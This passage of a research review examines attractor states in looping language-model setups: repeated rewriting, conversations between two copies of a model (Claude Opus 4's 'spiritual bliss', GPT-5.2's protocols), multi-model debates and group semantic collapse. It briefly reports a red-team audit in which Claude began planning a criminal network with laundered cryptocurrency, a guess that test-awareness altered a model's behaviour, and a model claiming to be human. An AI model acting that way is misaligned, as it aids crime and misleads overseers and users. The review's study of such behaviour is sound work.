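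Still, the attractors that the researchers estimated from the first 10 rounds roughly matched where the texts were after 50. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and the chains converged quickly to values near 0 from very different starting texts. One round was often not enough to predict the outcome. In one comparison on the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after the first round, but by the ninth round Llama's was much less toxic.

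### Which instructions pull hardest?

The pull toward an attractor was stronger when the model continued a text than when it took inspiration from it, and weaker still when it rephrased it. The difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was probably between 0.22 and 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1.

One set of GPT-3.5 chains shows why. All started from an angry message telling a Vietnam veteran's online opponent that he was no friend. After 50 rounds of rephrasing, the message was still a complaint about the opponent's behavior, but more politely worded. The inspiration chain ended with an essay on forming genuine connections, and the continuation chain ended with a tribute to a friend who had died. A rephrasing has to keep the message, but a continuation only has to follow from it, and the next round sees only the continuation.

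The three tasks differ in more than the freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also varied freedom alone. They asked Llama-3-8B to take inspiration from a text, with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom gave stronger attractors for every property except length. A higher temperature also strengthened the attractors in the rephrasing and inspiration tasks. This fits the view that attractor strength measures how much of the starting text's influence is lost, since random changes also erase that influence.

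Tacheny concludes that prompt design determines whether a loop settles. He ran two loops of 50 rounds with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both starting from a sentence about the power of music to connect people. In the first loop, he told the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping exactly the same meaning. In the second, he told it to summarize the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. The similarity between consecutive versions, on a scale adjusted to match human judgments, averaged above 0.85 in the first loop and below 0.5 in the second. The first loop stayed close to its subject, while the second kept moving to new ones and never formed a cluster.

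Even the first loop did not reach a fixed point. Its wording kept changing, and by round 20 it had added a "shared emotional vocabulary" through which music connects people. This run had five, two or one clusters, depending on how wide a cluster could be. The experiment used one run per instruction and a single starting sentence, so it tests recurrence but not convergence.

The two instructions also set different tasks, so the result doesn't show that small changes in wording matter, and other experiments suggest that they usually don't. Perez and colleagues got similar attractors from five rewordings of each instruction, and Gurkan and colleagues found convergence across 50 versions of their instruction, though at varying speeds.

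Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors in freer tasks, while Tacheny found none in a free-ranging loop. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Perez and colleagues measured single properties of the text and Tacheny measured the meaning of the whole text. For example, a loop can keep changing the subject and still settle into the same tone.

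## Where do conversations between two copies of one model end up, and why?

In a self-conversation, a program passes messages between two copies of the same model. Unlike repeated rewriting, this is an append loop, because every message stays in the transcript and both copies see all of it. Each copy sees its own messages labelled as the assistant's and the other copy's as the user's. Since the copies share the same weights, a single model is in effect continuing one transcript, with the labels swapped at every turn. No human or other outside source adds anything after the opening prompt, so the ending depends only on the model, the prompt, the rules of the setup and chance.

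### How Claude Opus 4 reached "spiritual bliss"

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports pre-release tests of both models. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. Their messages then filled with thanks and later became spiritual and poetic. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or blank space standing for silence. The messages drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned supernatural beings.

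In one example, the copies first proposed comparing how they process information. Midway through, they described their dialogue as consciousness celebrating its own creativity. The last messages consisted of "Namaste", a folded-hands emoji and stage directions for silence.

Anthropic also counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

| Word | Average uses per conversation | Conversations that contain it |
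|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% |
| love | 52.8 | 95% |

The last column is better evidence than the averages, because a few extreme conversations can raise an average. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 91 percent of the total. The last column still lacks a baseline from other long conversations, which matters because "every" and "always", the second and third most frequent words on Anthropic's list, would be common in many kinds of text.

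All of these conversations started from nearly the same prompt, so they are better evidence that the state recurs than that different starting points lead to it. Anthropic's automated audits started from more varied situations. Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and still reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of cases. An assigned task therefore usually kept the conversation out of that state for at least 50 turns. In one audit designed to provoke dangerous behavior, Claude began by planning a criminal network with hidden servers and laundered cryptocurrency, and ended with the characters for "one", "nothing" and "emptiness" and a few lines in the style of Zen Buddhism. Anthropic observed no other comparable state in the audits.

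In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about these experiments, Bowman and Fish describe another varied set of starting points. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, was looking for surprising behavior and wrote prompts modelled on the "infinite backrooms", a collection of online conversations between copies of Claude. Those transcripts mostly mixed end-of-the-world prophecy with the look of a computer terminal. Bowman got almost none of that, but the bliss state kept appearing. He adds that a prompt can steer the copies towards something else, but that copies given only a topic discuss it until they reach a natural stopping point, thank each other and move on to bliss.

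This is reasonable evidence of convergence, though Bowman gives no counts. Anthropic does not report disturbing any conversations that had already reached bliss, so we have no test of whether they would return to it.

### Later versions of Claude end elsewhere

Anthropic repeated the experiment on several generations of its models for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organizations in April 2026. It ran 200 conversations with each model, each 30 turns long and opening with some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and classified each conversation's main topic and ending.

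| Model | Most common main topic | Common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of conversations for Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the most common topic was the conversation itself (50 percent). Sonnet 4.6 ended 66 percent of its conversations in exchanges of single emoji, an even higher share than Opus 4.6.

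From the 4.5 generation onwards, none of the 200 conversations per model had the bliss ending, so the true rate for any one model is probably below about 1.5 percent. Chance therefore can't explain the change from Opus 4.1.

The 2025 figures for Opus 4 are harder to compare with these. The earlier figure of 90 to 100 percent was the share of conversations that explored consciousness at all, while the newer analysis counts only the main topic. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of notes on the newer card, puts consciousness at about 35 percent for Opus 4 by that measure. The definition of bliss also narrowed. In 2026 it meant long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas the 2025 description also covered quieter talk of cosmic unity. So the 32 percent for Opus 4.1 doesn't show that bliss was already becoming less common after Opus 4.

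The models also differed in their use of emoji. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, or about 44 per turn, compared with 37 per conversation for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. Older models favored stars and infinity signs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 waving hands and thumbs-ups, and Mythos Preview waves and seedlings. Anthropic considers it unclear whether such differences amount to personalities or are only stylistic habits from training.

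Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent to the end, but its conversations still got stuck. In one, the copies discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One copy promised not to answer if another symbol arrived. The other thanked it and said its own message would be the last, but the next message was a turtle emoji.

It is not known why bliss disappeared. *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5* relays a guess by janus, who popularized the term "mode collapse" for language models, that Sonnet 4.5's greater awareness of being tested may have dampened its mood. Opus 4 often began by remarking that it was talking to another AI and still reached bliss, so awareness of an unusual situation isn't enough to prevent it. But janus could still be right, because recognizing a test is different from recognizing another AI.

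Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has no section on self-conversations, and neither does its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September. In both, Anthropic assesses the models' welfare through interviews, choices between tasks, and signs of emotion in training and use.

### Other companies' models

Conversations between two copies of a model don't always turn spiritual. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026) tested models from many developers. They told each copy that it was a helpful assistant and let the two talk for 30 turns, starting each conversation from one of five prompts, such as "Let's have an open conversation. Explore freely." The endings varied widely between models, but most models ended in roughly the same way across the five prompts. The variation between models suggests that the setup, or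 something all assistants share, doesn't fully explain where these conversations end up.

| Model | Where its self-conversations tended to go |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Protocols, plans and templates, revised in version after version |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Invented jargon that turned into word salad |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Questions about its own honesty, then goodbyes and silence |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct | No single pattern; varied topics, with some endless goodbyes |

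The survey is good evidence that models differ, but five conversations per model are too few to show how often each model reaches its typical ending. A pattern that occurs in only 55 percent of conversations would still appear in all five about one time in twenty.

A commenter on the post measured repetition by compressing the published transcripts, since repetitive text compresses more. The files for Trinity Large, an open model, shrank 57-fold, compared with about 11-fold for GPT-5.2 and 12-fold for Claude Opus 4.5. The files also contain repeated formatting, so only the differences between models are informative. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were about equally repetitive by this measure but talked about very different things, so a model's theme and its tendency to repeat itself are separate properties.

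#### Attempts to steer GPT-5.2 away

The five prompts all invite free exploration, and another commenter objected that their relaxed tone might encourage spiritual or very positive text. But the survey also includes a conversation with a more specific start, in which aryaj and colleagues asked two copies of GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing. The copies began normally, moved on to why climbing gyms grade routes differently, and then started drafting a short explanation for strangers. They ended up repeating the same two slogans to each other, "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale".

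In another test, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid its usual behavior. It was not to design frameworks, number its versions, write code, build decision trees or discuss how AI systems think, and it was to talk the way a person would. The two copies began by talking about how busy days all feel alike. By turn 22, one copy was offering a decision procedure in which the other would choose two words from a menu and get a ten-minute task in return. The last message was a set of rules for writing a paragraph.

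This is a stronger result than the repeated endings alone. An instruction that the model sees at every step can keep a conversation in a pattern, but here the pattern appeared even though the instruction opposed it. However, this was only one conversation, and the rules applied from the start, so it tests whether a conversation reaches the pattern despite opposing instructions, not whether it returns there after being disturbed.

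With both the rules and the request to talk about climbing, the conversation stayed on climbing in all three runs, but the copies analysed in great technical detail how one slip of the foot leads to another. The instructions therefore kept the model out of its attractor if the attractor is defined by subject, but not if it is defined as a habit of breaking everything down into causes and fixes.

#### Two doubts about the Claude transcripts

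One reader of the published transcripts questioned the Claude Opus 4.5 runs. The copies immediately recognized that they were both AI systems, although the stated instruction told them only to be helpful assistants. The reader suspected that these runs had used a different instruction, which was still in the published code but switched off. If so, the comparison with the other models is not entirely fair, because the Claude copies knew something about the setup that the others had to work out.

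The other doubt concerned a conversation in which one copy announced that it had been a human facilitator all along. The message began with the label that Claude's chat format apparently uses to mark a human's turn. The reader suggested that the model had treated the previous message, which said the exchange was complete, as the end of a document and had written what might come next. The conversation also ended only because it reached the 30-turn limit. aryaj replied that the explanation was plausible and that the announcement had occurred only once. When aryaj continued the conversation, the model repeated that it was human, but it identified itself as Claude when told to answer directly. A single message that a formatting error could explain is weak evidence for an attractor.

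Mistakes about who is speaking may be common. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an informal weekend experiment, found that two Claudes either argued about which was the real one or realized that a program was connecting them and greeted the person running it.

### How the endings change during training

Testing only a finished model doesn't show which stage of training determined how its conversations with itself end, so aryaj and colleagues ran the same test on published intermediate versions of OLMo, a family of open models. They were testing the idea that a long self-conversation is so unlike the training examples that the model falls back on what it learned before post-training, when it only predicted text.

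The versions from supervised fine-tuning got stuck most completely. After 1,000 steps, OLMo repeated a list of its duties as an assistant, followed by a growing chain of postscripts offering further help. After 6,000 steps, all five conversations ended in exact 2-cycles, in which the copies kept exchanging the same paragraphs.

Preference training with DPO made the conversations much more varied, and they now included programming tutorials and a fantasy story with a plot that kept moving. The content was richest early in the reinforcement learning that followed, when the conversations included discussions of physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had become what aryaj and colleagues call "zen": short messages about being present, listening and waiting, decorated with leaves and hearts.

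These results don't fit well with the idea that the model simply reverts to its base-model behavior. The loops from the fine-tuning stage consisted of polite assistant phrases that the model learned in post-training, and the zen messages appeared only after further training. The base model's general tendency to copy earlier text might survive, however, and this tendency makes repetition loops self-reinforcing. In a conversation between two copies, the repeated text can be a whole message.

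The later stages of training first restored variety within conversations, then removed much of it again. This differs from mode collapse, in which preference training usually makes separate answers less varied. A model can give similar answers in separate conversations and still develop a single conversation well. Each version had only five conversations, so only the largest differences between versions are convincing.

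### Small biases that add up

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes an explanation that starts from an example with images. Gene Kogan gave ChatGPT a well-known photo and repeatedly asked for the same scene five seconds later. After hundreds of rounds, the images had become monstrous caricatures of Black people. The same thing happened when he asked ChatGPT only to reproduce the image. Alexander suggests that the model has a slight bias towards adding diversity, too small to notice in one picture, and that each round adds a little more until the features become grotesque.

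In Alexander's account, Claude has a slight bias towards spiritual subjects because Anthropic probably trained it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the character that best fits those traits is "kind of a hippie". Anthropic does list training for selected character traits among its methods for Opus 4, but it says it did not intentionally train the bliss behavior. Someone who asks Claude about flatworm genetics would never notice the bias, which becomes visible only when the model keeps building on its own output.

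A small calculation shows what the explanation needs. Let x be how spiritual a message is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that each message keeps a fraction a of the previous value and adds a bias b:

x(n+1) = a · x(n) + b

If a is below 1, x settles at b/(1 − a). With a bias of 0.02 and a = 0.5, it settles at 0.04, which is too small to notice. With a = 0.95, the same bias leads to 0.4. If a = 1, none of the drift fades between messages, and x reaches the top of the scale after 50 messages. So the size of the bias matters less than how much of it carries over from one message to the next. A user who keeps asking about flatworms keeps a low, while a second copy of the model continues the drift and adds to it.

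This explains why open-ended conversations reached bliss far more often than audits with an assigned task, and how a barely noticeable tendency could dominate the ending. Bowman thinks the account is about right. In his view, fine-tuning teaches models to take conversations in a warmer, more curious and open-hearted direction, and when that builds on itself 50 times, it produces mantras and spiral emoji.

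But the order of events is harder to explain. Clara Collier, one of Bowman and Fish's interviewers, pointed out that a self-reinforcing process should grow more manic, whereas long conversations eventually calm down. Bowman describes many turns of nothing, followed by a single candle emoji. Kyle Fish, who studies model welfare at Anthropic, adds that if talk about consciousness were simply reinforcing itself, the philosophy should keep getting deeper, but he saw a series of distinct phases instead.

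The equation above has the same limitation, because with a between 0 and 1, x moves steadily towards its final value and can't rise and then fall. At least one more variable has to change during the conversation. Perhaps excitement makes thanks more likely, thanks make a farewell more likely, and a farewell makes a short reply more likely. Each step would then be an ordinary conversational move, even though the conversation ends up somewhere strange.

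The explanation is also too flexible in its present form, because it infers each model's bias from the ending that the bias is supposed to explain. On this account, GPT-5.2 must have a slight bias towards engineering because it ends with protocols, and Haiku 4.5 must have one towards discussing the conversation because it ends that way. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure each model's bias in single replies first and then predict its ending. This could be difficult, since in experiments with the telephone game a model's first rewrite was often a poor guide to where a chain of rewrites ended.

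### Two assistants and no way out

Another explanation is that both copies have learned the assistant's role. Post-training teaches a model to respond to what a user wants and to offer more help, so when two copies talk, neither has a request. The climbing conversation began with one copy of GPT-5.2 asking about the other's style, level and goals so that it could tailor its advice. The other replied that it didn't climb and asked for the same three facts. In an open-ended conversation, each copy asked the other for job details so that it could tailor a career plan. One replied that it had no job and asked again. The other then made up an answer ("engineering") and continued from there.

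The fine-tuned versions of OLMo are the clearest case. They got stuck repeating empty assistant phrases, with one copy stating that it had no personal desires and the other thanking it for its understanding. The lack of a request seems to explain almost all of this behavior.

Conversations still escalated when aryaj and colleagues gave one copy the role of a user, so symmetrical roles are not the whole problem. With Grok, the imaginary user was bored at work and wanted help with a spreadsheet, but the chat turned into messages about fantasy football, video games and beer, full of capital letters and emoji. With Claude, the imaginary user said goodbye many times and exchanged hearts with the assistant before finally closing the laptop. A model playing a user can invent a request, but it has no real problem to solve and no reason to end the conversation.

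The copies' inability to leave may be the more important part of the explanation. When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They discussed philosophy and thanked each other warmly, as usual, but typically brought the conversation to a natural close before any spiritual language, emoji exchanges or silence appeared. The later phases therefore developed in conversations that would probably have been over if the program had not kept prompting the copies for another message.

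In many conversations between copies of other models, the copies seem unable to stop. Copies of Mythos Preview talked about their failure to end the conversation. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 exchanged single emoji, as did copies of Opus 4.6. In some conversations, copies of OLMo repeated farewells about harbors, tides and stars, changing the wording each time but keeping the same structure. Self-reinforcement would make another short reply more likely once the transcript contains several.

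Silence may not last either. In the survey's example from Claude Opus 4.5, the copies said goodbye and exchanged several empty messages. Then one remarked that trading silence was only the final form of the loop, the other agreed that even the silence had become a joke, and they said goodbye again. In the terms used for repetition loops, the silence was metastable, because the conversation left it without outside help. A single transcript can't show how regularly this happens.

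A different experiment suggests that the shrinking doesn't require a second copy. Anthropic had a user repeatedly send Mythos Preview only the word "hi". The replies expressed confusion for about seven turns and then became inventive, often telling a serial story. The stories grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns and often built to a climax at a round number. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The user never added warmth, agreement or new ideas, yet the replies still escalated and then declined. A long conversation without new information may be enough to produce that pattern.

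In less systematic tests with the same repeated greeting, Opus 4 listed fun facts about each number instead of drifting into spirituality. This could mean that the drift depended on a second copy responding in a similar way, but the tests were one-off trials.

The copies' inability to leave also can't explain all of the results. Conversations in the audits reached bliss while the auditor still had a purpose, and GPT-5.2 kept producing new versions of its plans instead of trying to leave. The exit experiment also has a weakness, because telling the copies that they may stop could encourage them to treat the conversation as something to wrap up.

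### Where the themes come from

The setup was the same for every model, so it can't explain why one model's conversations end with Sanskrit and another's with a checklist. The differences have to come from training in some way. The change between generations of Claude also suggests this, because Anthropic ran the same procedure on all of them and bliss still disappeared.

It is much less clear which part of training is responsible. Bowman explains that successive Claude models differ in their pretraining, data, and fine-tuning methods and mixture, so comparing them is far from a controlled experiment. OLMo's saved versions allow a more controlled comparison because each continues the training of an earlier one. That comparison suggests that late reinforcement learning can bring out quiet, meditative endings even in a model from another developer. Such endings therefore don't require Claude's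 particular character, although OLMo's conversations lacked the remarkable consistency of Opus 4's.

Models may learn the theme from descriptions of AI. Bowman thinks models' knowledge of how language models behave increasingly influences their own behavior. He and Fish had seen examples of the bliss state online before their experiments, so similar text may have been in Opus 4's training data. But the state became famous in 2025, and later Claude models probably had far more text about it in their training data. If descriptions were the main cause, bliss should have become more common in those models. Other changes in training may have outweighed this effect, but descriptions alone evidently don't determine how the conversations end.

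Fish finds it especially surprising that one theme dominated so completely, though not that two copies would push each other to some extreme. He suggests that many tendencies may be present, with this one just slightly stronger than the rest. Feedback between the copies could then make it dominate almost every conversation, much as repeated sharpening favors the most probable answer. If so, a small change in training could make a different tendency the strongest, and conversations could end differently from one model generation to the next even if nobody had tried to remove the old ending.

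### Does the model steer towards its ending?

The endings could reflect the model's preferences. With no user to please, the model has unusual freedom to choose where the conversation goes, and Opus 4 kept turning to consciousness. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts and asked it to interpret them, it described the interactions as positive, if it had experiences at all, and concluded that they should continue.

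These answers are weak evidence. Anthropic is not confident that Claude's reports about itself reveal anything meaningful about its welfare. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed Opus 4, found that simple changes in prompting could make the model either claim to be a person or largely dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. The transcripts were also full of approval, and the model may have kept up that tone when it commented on them.

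Choices between tasks are more informative than such reports. Anthropic had Opus 4 repeatedly choose between two tasks and complete the one it preferred. The model strongly avoided harmful tasks and favored open-ended ones such as "Do anything you like", but showed no consistent preference for any topic or type of task. Examples of highly rated tasks involved a short poem about a philosophical concept, a water filter, and an imaginary deep-sea creature. This fits a mild attraction to creative and philosophical work, but not an overriding wish to talk about consciousness.

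The exit experiment is harder to reconcile with a preference for bliss. If the copies were steering towards that state, they should have stayed until they reached it, but they left after about seven turns. They did discuss consciousness before leaving, so they may still have a preference for that subject. The later spiritual phase looks more like the result of many local choices. Each reply can be the most natural response to the previous message even if the model would not choose where the conversation ends up.

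Later models show even less sign of a goal. Anthropic observed that some conversations began with a small task the copies had invented, but the task faded within a few turns. The copies then either signalled that the conversation should end or drifted into repetition with no apparent purpose. In the "hi" experiment, Mythos Preview sometimes encouraged the user to continue, but it also often tried to get the user to write something else and promised an enthusiastic answer to any other message.

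A better test would offer the exit only after a conversation had reached its typical end state. The copies should then stay if they prefer that state and leave if they had only been unable to stop. The test would also need to offer the exit at other points in matched conversations, to separate the effect of announcing it from the effect of the state.

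## What happens when different models, or many models, talk to each other?

When two copies of one model talk to each other, the conversation often ends in a way that is typical of that model, such as spiritual bliss for Claude Opus 4 or plans and protocols for GPT-5.2. If these endings are attractors, each model should also move a conversation with a different model toward its own typical ending. The outcome would then show which model has the stronger influence.

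### Debates between two models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 topics, from the death penalty to New Year's resolutions, for 20 turns each. One side's instructions included an argument for a proposal, and the other side's included an argument against it. Seven models debated copies of themselves and also other models, in 17 pairings. Because of its cost, an eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for 10 turns.

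Ko and Geiping converted every reply into an embedding of 384 numbers. Replies on the same topic, such as the death penalty, resemble one another whichever model writes them, so Ko and Geiping subtracted the topic's average embedding from that of each reply. The adjusted embedding mainly reflects the model, its role and the course of the conversation. A debate's endpoint is the adjusted embedding of its last reply.

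To test whether each model has a region of its own, they calculated a separation score from the same-model debates:

S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, where B is the other model for which this distance is smallest. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that the nearest other model lies outside A's own spread.

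But the score is above 1 for any data, because the average squared distance always splits into three parts:

D(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + c²

where c is the distance between the two centres. Dividing by W(A) gives 1 plus something positive. If two models wrote in exactly the same way, c would be close to zero, the spreads would be equal, and both models would score about 2. Four of the eight models score less than that, because their nearest neighbor, Gemini Flash, has an unusually small spread. The score therefore can't show whether the models have separate regions.

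Ko and Geiping also report a silhouette score, which is more informative. It ranges from −1 to 1 and compares an endpoint's distance from other endpoints of the same model with its distance from those of the nearest other model. In a two-dimensional projection the score was 0.07, higher than random labels would produce, so the endpoints cluster by model, but weakly.

Conversations on different topics also didn't generally converge. The spread across topics shrank between the first and last turns for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but grew for the other five models. This comparison may understate convergence, because six of the eight models have exactly the same spread at the first turn. That turn is probably the scripted opening, which would vary less than free replies.

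Three controls support the claim that the clusters come from the models. The trajectories still separated when both sides had a neutral role instead of opposing ones. Selected debates ended in similar regions when Ko and Geiping repeated them with three random seeds. They present both results as plots, without a numerical comparison. The pairs that moved closest together were largely the same with a different embedding model.

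### Who moves toward whom?

For the mixed debates, Ko and Geiping compared each model's endpoint with its endpoint on the same topic when it debated itself. Let s(A) be model A's endpoint in the same-model debate and m(A) its endpoint in the debate with B. The contraction measures how much closer together the two models end up:

C = 1 − |m(A) − m(B)| / |s(A) − s(B)|

The pull measures how far A has moved along the straight line toward B's usual endpoint:

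α(A) = (m(A) − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|²

The dot denotes the dot product, which measures movement in B's direction. Suppose A usually ends at 0 on a line and B at 10, but in their joint debate A ends at 3 and B at 8. A's pull is 0.3, B's is 0.2, and the contraction is 50 percent.

The contraction averaged 23.6 percent but varied considerably between models. It was highest for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, at 68 percent, and slightly negative for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Most models therefore kept much of their usual distance from each other.

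| Model | Pull toward the partner | Spread of endpoints in same-model debates, W |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.384 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.588 | 0.375 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.540 | 0.072 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.138 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.300 |

GPT-4.1 nano's figure is based on only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't show that the model is easily moved in general. Claude Haiku talked to five partners and moved less than each of them, although the difference from Qwen was within the margin of error.

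Chance alone can produce a positive pull. If two models' endpoints are random draws from the same distribution and neither model influences the other, A's endpoint in the mixed debate is a third random draw, as likely to lie near B's usual endpoint as near A's. The pull then averages 0.5. Real models differ, which lowers this baseline, but Ko and Geiping don't report it. A low pull is therefore better evidence than a high one. Haiku's endpoints vary a lot from topic to topic, and if they vary as much from run to run, its low pull is especially striking.

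The 23.6 percent contraction has a similar problem, because some of it probably comes from the two models sharing a transcript. Two models in the same debate are usually discussing the same point, whereas one debate about free college may end on student debt and another on taxes.

The models also moved a long way off the line between their usual endpoints, by 0.817 times the length of that line on average. This is only weak evidence that the pairs reached places neither model visits alone, because the figure was still 0.752 when Ko and Geiping substituted the model's endpoint from a same-model debate on another topic. Only the small difference between the two figures can be an effect of the partner. In a space of 384 dimensions, most differences between two texts lie off any particular line.

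Haiku's partners commented on the conversation itself more often than they did when debating their own copies. A language model classified the argumentative moves in every reply, and these comments made up 33 percent of the moves in Haiku's debates with itself, compared with 12 percent for Qwen 3.5. Anthropic had also found that two copies of Haiku 4.5 tended to comment on their conversation when they talked freely. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 instead made their partners more flattering.

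### A basin or a style?

Ko and Geiping describe each model's region as an "attractor-like basin". A simpler explanation for these regions is that each model has a recognizable style, which the embedding captures. Each model's replies would then cluster even if no reply affected the next.

Style alone doesn't easily explain the changes over time. The same-model trajectories separated gradually, whereas a fixed style should appear in the first reply. The debates also became friendlier. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. But the models may have run out of arguments, each becoming friendly in its own style.

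A return test could separate these explanations. For example, Gemini Flash could debate Haiku for ten turns, and then a second copy of Gemini could replace Haiku. If the conversation then moved to Gemini's usual endpoint despite the ten turns of Haiku's text in its context, Gemini's region would look much more like a basin. Ko and Geiping did not run this kind of test. A mixed debate is a kind of disturbance, but it continues until the last turn, so a return can't be observed.

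The regions are also a poor guide to the opinions in a debate, because Grok's endpoints could lie close to its partner's even though the two still disagreed. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral positions whichever side they had to defend, while Grok kept a strongly supportive stance.

### Groups that stop exploring

A conversation can develop further when it runs longer or includes more models. The standard setup in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a group of three copies of one model with no task, topic or assigned roles. In each round, every copy writes a message, and other copies can react. The context contains recent messages and older ones that the software retrieves because they seem relevant. This is an append loop with limited space, where text that has dropped out can return.

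Kong and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for 1,000 rounds, three times each. They combined the text of every ten rounds into one embedding e(t) and measured how far its meaning had moved from the first ten rounds:

d(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), e(1))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, so d is 0 when the meaning hasn't changed. Over the last 500 rounds, d averaged only 0.19. It rose early and then levelled off, with no detectable trend in the second half of the runs, but the groups kept using new words. Kong and colleagues call this combination of growing vocabulary and limited meaning semantic collapse.

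The distance from the first block can plateau without any narrowing. If a group drew its subject at random from a fixed list every ten rounds, the average distance would be the same throughout. To show narrowing, a study has to measure the variety within each stretch of text.

That variety fell, though by less than "collapse" suggests. The Vendi score estimates the share of text samples that are effectively distinct. For samples of equal length, it fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third. A separate analysis using word counts instead of embeddings estimated that a ten-round block covered 2.4 topics in the first 100 rounds and 1.6 in the last 100.

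Human discussions were more varied than those between models. Kong and colleagues had groups of models discuss six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, then compared equal amounts of text from the models and from Reddit. The average distance from the opening was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for models. More people than models contributed to each discussion, but adjusting for this reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.13. Another difference is harder to adjust for. People on Reddit often answer the original question without reading one another, so a thread isn't quite a conversation.

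The DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna groups moved toward more collectivist language, while the GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 groups moved toward more individualist language. All four produced more questions over time. A classifier trained on separate 200-round conversations could still identify the models over 1,000 rounds, giving the correct one an average probability of 0.72 to 0.99, compared with 0.20 by chance. This agrees with Ko and Geiping's finding that each model stays in its own region, but a stable style would produce the same result.

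### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They changed the prompts and personas, allowed longer replies, removed the memory, used models with weaker safety training and switched to other software for running agents. None of these reliably made the conversations broader while keeping them coherent.

| Change | Result |
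|---|---|
| Temperature of 2 instead of 0 | Phi-4 used 36 times as many different words, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 |
| Three different models in one group | No reliable gain in variety |
| Weaker tendency to agree with others | No reliable gain, although the bias fell by 58 percent on a separate test |
| Training that rewards new meanings | Separate runs moved apart, each into its own kind of nonsense |
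| One, five or ten agents instead of three | The same early movement, followed by a slowdown |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | A brief displacement |

The first result also shows a weakness in the measure. At a temperature of 2, the agents often wrote word fragments in several languages, and the embedding model apparently gives all such text similar embeddings. A low distance can therefore mean either that a group has stuck to its subject or that it has stopped making sense. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so an intervention with a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

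The experiment with unrelated text comes closest to testing whether conversations return to an earlier state after a disturbance. In three runs of GPT-4-mini, Kong and colleagues periodically added passages on other subjects to the agents' prompts. The conversations moved away, then returned to their earlier low level of variety. But the software did not save the passages in the agents' memory, so most of the earlier conversation was still available after the passages were removed. The result shows that a group can recover from an interruption when it still has most of its history. Writing the passages into memory, or deleting part of the history, would be a harder test.

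A single model that kept reading its own output showed the same early movement and slowdown, so the effect may not require a partner or a tendency to agree with one. Kong and colleagues suggest that it occurs because old text feeds back into new text. They replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B and examined its induction heads, the components that find an earlier passage and promote its continuation. In 759 cases where these heads were active, the old continuation was the model's most probable next token 61 percent of the time. This links the slow narrowing of a conversation to the copying that researchers suspect causes repetition loops. However, as in the work on those loops, nobody switched the heads off to see whether the effect disappeared.

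### Pairs that repeat each other

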